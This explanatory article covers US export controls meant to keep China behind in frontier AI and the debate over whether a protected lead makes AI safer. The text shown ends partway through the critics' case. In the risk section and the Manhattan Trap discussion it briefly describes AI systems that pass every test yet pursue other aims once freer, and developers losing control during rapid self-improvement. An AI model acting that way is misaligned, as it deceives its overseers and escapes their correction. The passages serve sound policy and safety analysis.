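# Containing China to secure a lead in frontier AI, and what it means for safety

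## What containing China means in AI, and the measures that make it up

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It has since moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries, and in 2026 it placed controls on two AI models and later lifted them. The main tool is the export control, a rule that bans the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or requires a licence for it. Washington has several reasons for these rules, including keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons programmes. As AI has advanced, the rules have increasingly also been meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

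People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about this policy. Some support it because a comfortable lead could give careful developers time to make their systems safe. Others think pursuing that lead is one of the more likely ways to cause a catastrophe.

### The word "containment"

The term "containment" comes from the early Cold War. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan, writing anonymously in *Foreign Affairs*, argued for a patient and firm containment of Soviet expansion, and a series of presidents pursued it through alliances, garrisons and embargoes. The embargoes are the closest precedent for today's policy. For more than four decades the United States and its allies ran a committee known as CoCom, which kept lists of machine tools, electronics and computers that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

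In AI, containment means limiting a rival state's access to the inputs of advanced AI so that it stays behind. That aim distinguishes containment from ordinary arms control, such as a ban on selling chips to the Chinese army. It would be containment to ban sales of the same chips to a Chinese chatbot company because its models might otherwise catch up.

American officials seldom accept the word "containment". The Biden administration spoke of a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest, and Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, denied in 2023 that the measures amounted to a technology blockade. But Sullivan had stated the aim most plainly in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first large package of controls. He said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals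 in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. A government that wants the largest possible lead has reason to slow its rivals as well as speed up its own progress, so this policy is containment in the sense used above.

Chinese officials use the word more freely. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Officials also use other terms. When Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, the foreign ministry complained of coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

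Western critics use the word too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, attacks American efforts to "contain China via compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. According to the essay, AI safety researchers popularised hardware controls as a way to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI, and around 2021 and 2022 people in Washington turned the idea into a policy aimed at one country. If that is right, the policy grew partly out of concern about safety, which helps explain why people with the same fears now both support and oppose it.

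### Why chips are the lever

An AI developer needs data, talented people, good algorithms and compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Data and algorithms can cross borders instantly, and people can move abroad or share what they know. Compute comes from specialised chips, which are physical objects, and a frontier model needs many of them. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that the largest single cluster in March 2025 held more than 200,000 AI chips, at a market price of $25,000 to $60,000 each. A purchase that large is hard to hide, though smugglers have still moved many chips.

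What makes the restriction practical is how few companies can do each step.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's leading AI chips, followed by AMD, Google and a few others. Almost none of these designers own factories. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the best chips. Only Samsung and Intel come near its level.

The factories depend on lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older deep ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet machines. A factory without one can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's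 most advanced maker of logic chips, reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine in April 2018 and never received it. Allen describes SMIC as stuck for years at the "7 nanometre" generation of chips, which Apple and Huawei were already putting into phones in 2018.

High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

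Most of these companies are not American, but the United States can restrict their sales through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Hardly any advanced factory runs without American tools, so American licence requirements also bind factories in Taiwan. For ASML's machines and their Japanese counterparts, the United States has relied more on diplomacy, and the Dutch and Japanese governments now have their own controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both countries as having joined unwillingly and still resisting parts of the arrangement.

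Chinese executives confirm that export controls on chips have some effect. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Allen calls the gap in computing resources almost certainly the largest single advantage the United States has over China in AI. In the same testimony, he is more cautious about whether controls reliably slow a country down. China came to dominate solar cells, where the United States applied no controls, and its progress in chips has varied more with how hard each part of the technology is than with how strictly the United States controlled it.

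### Four ways in, and how Washington restricts each

**Chip sales.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China any chip that passed two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800 for China, which kept most of the processing speed but exchanged data at a rate just below the threshold.

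A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The new test rests mainly on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, scores about 15,800, and the strictest licence requirement begins at 4,800. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to sell such chips to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters later doubted whether that requirement had survived other changes, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it had.

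BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added about 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve.

The most ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was never enforced. Published in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have been able to buy almost freely, most other countries would have faced ceilings, and China and other states under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced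 semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

Policy on sales to China itself then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had built to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The H20 is weak at the computation needed for training but good at inference, which means running a finished model for users. By July the administration had reversed that decision, and in August it agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The rule that put this into effect, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half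 the volume sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users, and each shipment must pass testing in the United States before it leaves. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

In nine months, the export ceiling rose from below the H20 to above the H200. Because the controls have not been constant since 2022, it is harder to judge their success or failure from China's progress. Some of the changes came from bargaining over trade. In November 2025, during a truce with Beijing, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) delayed for a year a new rule that would have extended restrictions from listed companies to their affiliates.

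**Chipmaking equipment.** These controls are older than the ones on AI chips. The first Trump administration worked to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had been making Huawei's own AI chip. The October 2022 package went further and restricted American tools, parts and expertise for any Chinese factory making advanced chips. The expertise mattered a great deal because equipment makers had previously helped Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and fix production problems. Industry sources told Allen that some of these companies had also done contract research on advanced processes for those customers.

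Allen considers the equipment controls the most important because they affect whether China can ever replace the chips it cannot buy. The controls have not reduced China's spending on equipment. Chinese factories have bought older tools instead of advanced ones and made more of the simpler chips, while the advanced tools have gone to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe.

**Remote access** means using a data centre in another country over the internet, which may let a company rent chips it can't buy. American law allowed Chinese companies to do this until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity is not an export, because no object or software changes hands (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Nobody was training frontier models in rented data centres when BIS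 gave that advice, but by 2025 Chinese companies were renting American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to bring such rental under export law. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-November, mentioned passage by the House but no later step. By then the administration had acted through its own rule.

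A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it. The diffusion framework would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because export licences can't control a file that has already been published. The administration never enforced the control on weights.

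In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. By mid-July it had lifted them, after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). Better safeguards do little to preserve a lead over China, so the government's decision to lift the controls in response to them suggests it was at least as worried about what users anywhere might do with the models as about keeping that lead.

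American companies also restrict Chinese access to their models themselves. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in 2024, and Anthropic has refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership since 2025, partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The newest measure targets the rental of computing power. BIS released it on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, shortly after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In its announcement, BIS (2026) makes the unusual admission that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The announcement also refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips. The phrase probably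 dates from September, when the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than treating rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The fullest account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work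 as one count together. The condition still applies after the sale, so an operator who bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later makes them available to Chinese ones.

760 chips is very few compared with the 200,000 in the largest cluster in early 2025. A Chinese company could still rent modest numbers of chips in several unconnected places. That would be enough to serve many users, but much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. This fits the rule's stated aim of hindering companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

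Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. The Commerce Department judges that chips sold there are more likely than normal to end up somewhere forbidden. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a front company to get AI chips made abroad, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion framework, including the dormant control on model weights.

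Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and may still change the text.

Beijing protested the next day and threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The tone was warm, but they did not settle the dispute over chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

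Congress has moved faster. Jensen Huang of Nvidia testified to the Senate on 3 December about the suspected diversion of chips, and members of both parties wanted stricter laws afterwards. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures and was expected to pass within days. The three measures do not include Lawler's bill on remote access.

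- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would take that decision out of the president's hands.
- The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after sale, so that officials can tell when they have gone astray.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it would also ban ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best that China can still buy.

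McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomes the November rule but points out that American law still does not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States.

### The risks at stake

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on a vast scale. One possible source is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Developers train a model until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its aims directly, so it may behave well in every test and still pursue something else once it has more freedom or ability. Alignment is the work of preventing this, and it takes time, which is why a few months' lead could matter. Another source is misuse. A state, a criminal group or a single person might use a capable model to design a biological weapon or attack the computer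 systems a country depends on. Great powers might also go to war, for instance if one strikes first because it believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Finally, a government or small group with far better AI than everyone else might establish a tyranny that its subjects could never remove.

The export controls affect all of these at once, perhaps in different directions. A measure that keeps powerful models from a dictatorship might also hurry the developers who are ahead or frighten the country that is behind. The question is whether a lead that the United States gains by holding China back raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe.

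## The case that a protected lead makes AI safer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the simplest version of the case in early 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He argued that if the United States is two years ahead, American developers could spend six months making sure what they build is safe and still be a year and a half ahead. If the two countries are level, spending those six months would put the United States six months behind, and a government that fears Chinese AI will not want its companies to do that.

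A country with a lead in AI can give up some months of it to test, align and secure its models before going further. It can gain that lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States would need to do some of both, but that moving faster leaves less time to be careful. He saw no contradiction between supporting export controls and worrying about a race, because the controls widen the gap without taking away that time.

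The full argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company or country decides.
2. In a close race, companies and governments skip precautions.
3. A wide lead removes that pressure and leaves time for safety work.
4. The country in front can set the rules for the technology and bargain from strength.
5. An authoritarian state in the lead would be a catastrophe in itself, even if its AI did exactly what it was told.

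### How the argument took shape

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a longer lead over China would give developers more time for safety work. He expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. At some point in that period, developers might have to stop for half a year to be sure of their systems, or turn much of their compute over to alignment research. He thought they could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but would not dare with a two-month lead for fear that China would get there first.

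Aschenbrenner welcomed the export controls but doubted they would be enough. He thought China might well produce 7-nanometre chips in large numbers within a few years, build power stations faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. His most urgent advice was to protect American laboratories from spies.

Amodei's argument centres on chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment to make them. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to American ones on some tasks. He then expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which American companies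 would have. He argued that if China had them too, it might put more of its talent and industry into military uses and pull ahead overall. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, perhaps for a long time, because their AI would help them build better AI. He thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide a million.

In a footnote to that essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, but not to deny them AI's benefits for science, medicine and the quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI," he wrote. It is hard to separate these uses by controlling chips, since the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. Three months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had proposed giving adversaries all the benefits on the condition that they give up competing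 with the democracies. Under the approach in the two essays, China could have many of the products of powerful AI, on certain conditions, but not an independent ability to make it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May that describes two possible worlds in 2028. Anthropic wants the best American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In the paper, it put the existing lead at several months or more. In July its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months on average, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

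In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington has tightened its controls, and well-funded enforcement is hindering smugglers and Chinese renters of overseas chips. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a model with a leap in ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell to hardly anyone besides a few autocracies. More countries join the American side because of its lead, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other matters.

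In the other scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened its rules. Chinese developers are only a few months behind, thanks to distillation, rented and smuggled chips, and the use of American models in their own research. China makes up for slightly weaker models by using them sooner in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers get further into the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheap, adequate models and giving Beijing influence there.

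Anthropic warns in its introduction of Chinese companies overtaking America, but in its bad scenario they are still slightly behind. The gap in that scenario is roughly the one Chhabra described in July, or somewhat smaller. So Anthropic is claiming that a lead of only several months is dangerous if it persists until AI is much more powerful.

The company asks policymakers for three things:

- **Closing the gaps in the controls.** This covers smuggled chips, data centres abroad and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement. The rule of November 2026 has since dealt with part of the rental problem.
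- **Restricting Chinese access to American models.** Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and wants American companies to share information about it with each other and with the government.
- **Promoting American AI abroad,** so that other countries build on American chips and models before Chinese suppliers are established there.

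Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the two scenarios a false choice in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He thinks several other futures are more likely than either. The scenarios omit, for example, a future in which the two governments agree on limits while their developers are nearly level. Supporters of the lead leave it out because they think such an agreement would not hold.

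### The pressure of a close race

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that someone will build powerful AI regardless, because it takes little more than the right combination of data and computation. If one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop when the prize is so large and nobody could enforce a promise. He thinks only a slight slowdown is possible. Democracies could deny autocracies chips and use the time gained to build more carefully, but he expects to gain only a few years because China will eventually make its own chips.

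The controls create a temporary lead, which helps with safety only if the dangerous systems arrive before it ends. Ding challenges the argument on this timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic expected it in 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that it is two years away. Ding, who studies how general-purpose technologies spread, also found that electricity took decades to change armies. If AI takes ten years or more to alter national power, the controls may do more to speed up China's own chip industry than to hold back its AI.

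Amodei replies that he would withhold chips even if powerful AI were much further off, because China is determined to build a chip industry in any case and selling it chips would only help its AI developers in the meantime. Short timelines have also become easier to defend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's history is a better guide to factories and armies than to software, where people can use a new ability almost as soon as it exists.

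In the 2028 paper, Anthropic describes how a close race pushes companies to release models sooner and test them less, and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI safety bills were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He wants to widen the gap enough that the United States could slow down and still be ahead.

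His own example gives a rough test of how wide that gap must be. If the lead is six to nine months, a six-month delay leaves zero to three months, which is about where Aschenbrenner thought there would be no margin for safety. The same delay would leave six months of a 12-month lead and 18 months of a 24-month lead. So by supporters' own numbers, the lead that Chhabra described is too small to allow the caution they have in mind. That is an argument for tighter controls, provided they can produce a much larger lead.

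### Setting the rules from in front

Aschenbrenner thought it fanciful to hope for a safety treaty during a close race. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. An agreement to cut to almost no warheads, or one made while the technology was changing fast, would be unstable because a small secret programme could upset the balance. An AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason if a few months' lead could be decisive.

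He therefore wanted the United States to secure its lead before bargaining with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, backed by American military power, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building nuclear weapons.

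The coalition Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would work in a similar way. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on AI's dangers. Membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, and ideally every country would eventually join.

The least developed part of the case is the claim that a large American advantage would improve the prospects for engaging China on safety. Anthropic makes this claim several times in the 2028 paper but gives no example of it happening. In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that agreements might make things 10 per cent safer, which was worth having, but that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country would achieve much more. Ding worries that tighter chip controls will themselves undermine cooperation, and he thinks Anthropic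 should at least acknowledge this drawback.

### An authoritarian lead

Every dictatorship so far has needed people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and there are limits to what those people will do. Amodei fears that powerful AI will remove this check. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he imagines systems that read all of a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, armed drones that follow every citizen, and propaganda tailored to each person using years of information about them. Aschenbrenner argues that such rule could be permanent, because a ruler whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would have no reason to fear a coup or a revolt. He says he favours free countries because they can discover and correct their mistakes, not because he is sure of their values.

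Both men worry most about China. It has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that has already used facial recognition and mass data collection against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They also fear what it could do abroad. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, since AI might locate its submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. Conquest by propaganda and surveillance might also never reach a point where nuclear retaliation made sense.

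Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a serious concern but thinks it would take far more than Chinese parity in AI to entrench repression around the world. He compares the idea that AI will spread repression to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. That evidence counts against Anthropic's scenario of China winning through faster adoption. It is less reassuring about surveillance technology, which the Chinese state has been quick to adopt.

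Amodei points out that even if several powers had equally good AI, each could still crush dissent at home. So could a power two years behind. If American systems are good enough to run a permanent police state in 2028, Chinese systems will be good enough by 2030. A lead might protect other countries from China, but for people inside China it mostly postpones the danger, unless the leading countries use their advantage to change how Beijing behaves. Amodei hopes they would, and writes of a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

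He thinks the countries in the lead could also lose their freedom. Democracies with advanced AI are second on his list of possible tyrants, after the Chinese Communist Party, and the list also includes AI companies. He therefore wants strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda.

### Safety and political values are separate arguments

Writers on this subject usually present the dangers of a close race and of an authoritarian lead together, but either could be real without the other.

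If America's only serious rival in AI were Japan, hardly anyone would fear tyranny. But if the two countries were level, their companies would still be tempted to cut their tests short, and a wide lead would still give the leader time. On safety grounds alone, the lead should go to whichever country is more likely to use that time well. Anyone convinced that Chinese developers were more careful would therefore have to prefer a Chinese lead.

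If alignment turned out to be easy and every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, there would be far less reason to use a lead for safety work. But a dictatorship with the best AI would be at least as frightening, because its systems would always obey. Someone could therefore fully accept the argument about dictatorship and still think the risk of losing control of AI is negligible.

The two arguments also have opposite implications for how to use a lead. Someone who mainly fears tyranny has reason to preserve all of it, while someone who mainly fears loss of control wants to use as much of it as safety requires. Amodei acknowledges the tension between taking time to build carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. The United States could do both with a two-year lead, but with a short one it would have to choose, and Aschenbrenner expected it would almost certainly race.

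Anthropic's published case emphasizes political values more than safety. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is about military and national power and does not mention making AI safe. The 2028 paper devotes two paragraphs to the danger of a close race. The "breathing room" in its good scenario is time for democracies to set rules and norms, and Anthropic does not describe anyone using it to delay a model. People who support containment only for safety cannot assume that its other supporters would use the lead the same way.

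### Whether anyone would spend it

A lead over China would allow American companies to be cautious but wouldn't force them to be, because they also compete with each other. Holding China back does nothing to slow OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's plans show how strong that competition is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the prospectus for the company's share sale. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, since it wanted most measures for slowing down to apply across the industry. He also found that its business plan depended on recursive self-improvement, without which the company expected to lose to its rivals.

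Amodei replies that domestic rivals are an easier problem because Congress can bind all American companies with one law, while no one can bind both the United States and China. His June 2026 essay proposes such a law, modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, and the government could block a release. He has since gone further and called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of the growth in AI's abilities. On this view, export controls give American companies enough of a lead to be regulated without falling behind China, and regulation makes them use that lead to work on safety.

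That answer is coherent, but it makes the claim for containment more modest, because the controls make AI safer only if regulation accompanies them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both his export controls and his proposals for regulation. If Washington adopts the controls without the regulation, it gets a longer lead but no assurance that anyone will use it for safety.

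Supporters can still argue that a lead only has to make caution more likely than it would be in a level race. With China two years behind, a senator who opposes a safety law loses one good objection, though people may keep making it. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and scale up faster. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Still, a company in front can always point to someone behind it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both give six months as an example of how much of a lead developers might use for caution, but neither says how large the lead should be before they start.

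### The advocates' commercial interests

Anthropic sells access to models that compete with Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download for free. In June 2026 Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were just as good (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). The three requests in the 2028 paper would all help Anthropic against such competitors, because its Chinese rivals would have less compute and more trouble copying its models, and the US government would promote American products abroad.

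Chinese critics have emphasised Anthropic's financial stake. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, gives the official view in the title of its article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a more careful case in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that Amodei's warnings advertise Anthropic's safety expertise to investors, and that compulsory testing would burden smaller developers far more than a company that already does it. Ding adds that many people who could criticise the 2028 paper well now work for Anthropic or hope to. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in AI too, having founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

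Anthropic's defence is that its position has hurt its own business. In September 2025 it began refusing to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies, which an executive said would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Fudan paper itself describes a second setback, from the temporary export controls on Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department imposed these controls on 12 June 2026, which the paper dates to the day after Amodei's essay. The order shut out foreign users, and because Anthropic could not easily separate them from American ones, the company switched the models off for everyone.

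The lost sales are some evidence of sincerity, though cutting off Chinese customers also made it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Anthropic's models. The order of 12 June shows that a government that controls AI for security reasons can hurt the companies that encouraged it, though Anthropic did not choose that sacrifice. The other side has a financial interest too, since Nvidia would earn more if it could sell China its best chips.

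None of this settles whether the argument is right. Anyone can judge whether a close race makes companies careless, no matter who raises the point. Anthropic's interest matters more when the company is also the main source of evidence. For example, Chhabra said in July that the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Outsiders cannot see the account records that would help test that estimate, which supports one of Anthropic's three requests.

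## The case that pursuing a lead makes catastrophe more likely

Critics of the policy mostly agree that careful developers could make good use of extra time. They doubt that a country can gain that time by racing ahead of a rival or holding it back, because the rival will react and the leading country may build something it cannot control. Much of their writing is about racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Chip controls are a different policy, since a government could refuse to sell chips to China and still make its own companies go slowly. Strong arguments against racing may therefore apply only weakly to containment.

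### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the usual reasons for such a project are also reasons not to start it.

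Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage so decisive that even a nuclear power could not deter it, and the second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without the first assumption there is no need to hurry, because coming second would be bearable, and without the second there is no reason to think China is racing. If both are true, they see three dangers, and a country would have to survive all three to win.

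The first is war. China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of this:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States hides its progress. That is unlikely to work when the project needs enormous data centres and the power to run them.
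- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that American developers have no time to spare for safety.

The last condition is awkward for supporters of containment. They want a lead wide enough to leave room for caution, but China would have little hope of overturning such a lead and so would lose its reason to be patient.

Other opponents of racing are less sure that it would lead to war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Researchers also disagree about whether AI could upset the nuclear balance at all, a question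 discussed throughout Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to hurry. This is the trap for people who want superintelligence for its military power. It is less of a trap for people who want a lead only to gain time for safety, because they do not need to assume that superintelligence would win wars. They would still have to worry about whether Chinese leaders believed it would.

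The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that if AI could defeat every army on earth, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. They also think a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, because gradual progress would give other countries time to copy it or interfere. Fast improvement gives developers less time to work on control, and methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one. A race makes this worse by moving researchers from control to capabilities.

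The obvious reply is Aschenbrenner's proposal to "cash in" part of a lead. A wide lead would be most useful when it was needed if the leader could stop just before the fastest stretch of AI progress. But the developers would have to recognise that point before they passed it, and their government would have to let them stop.

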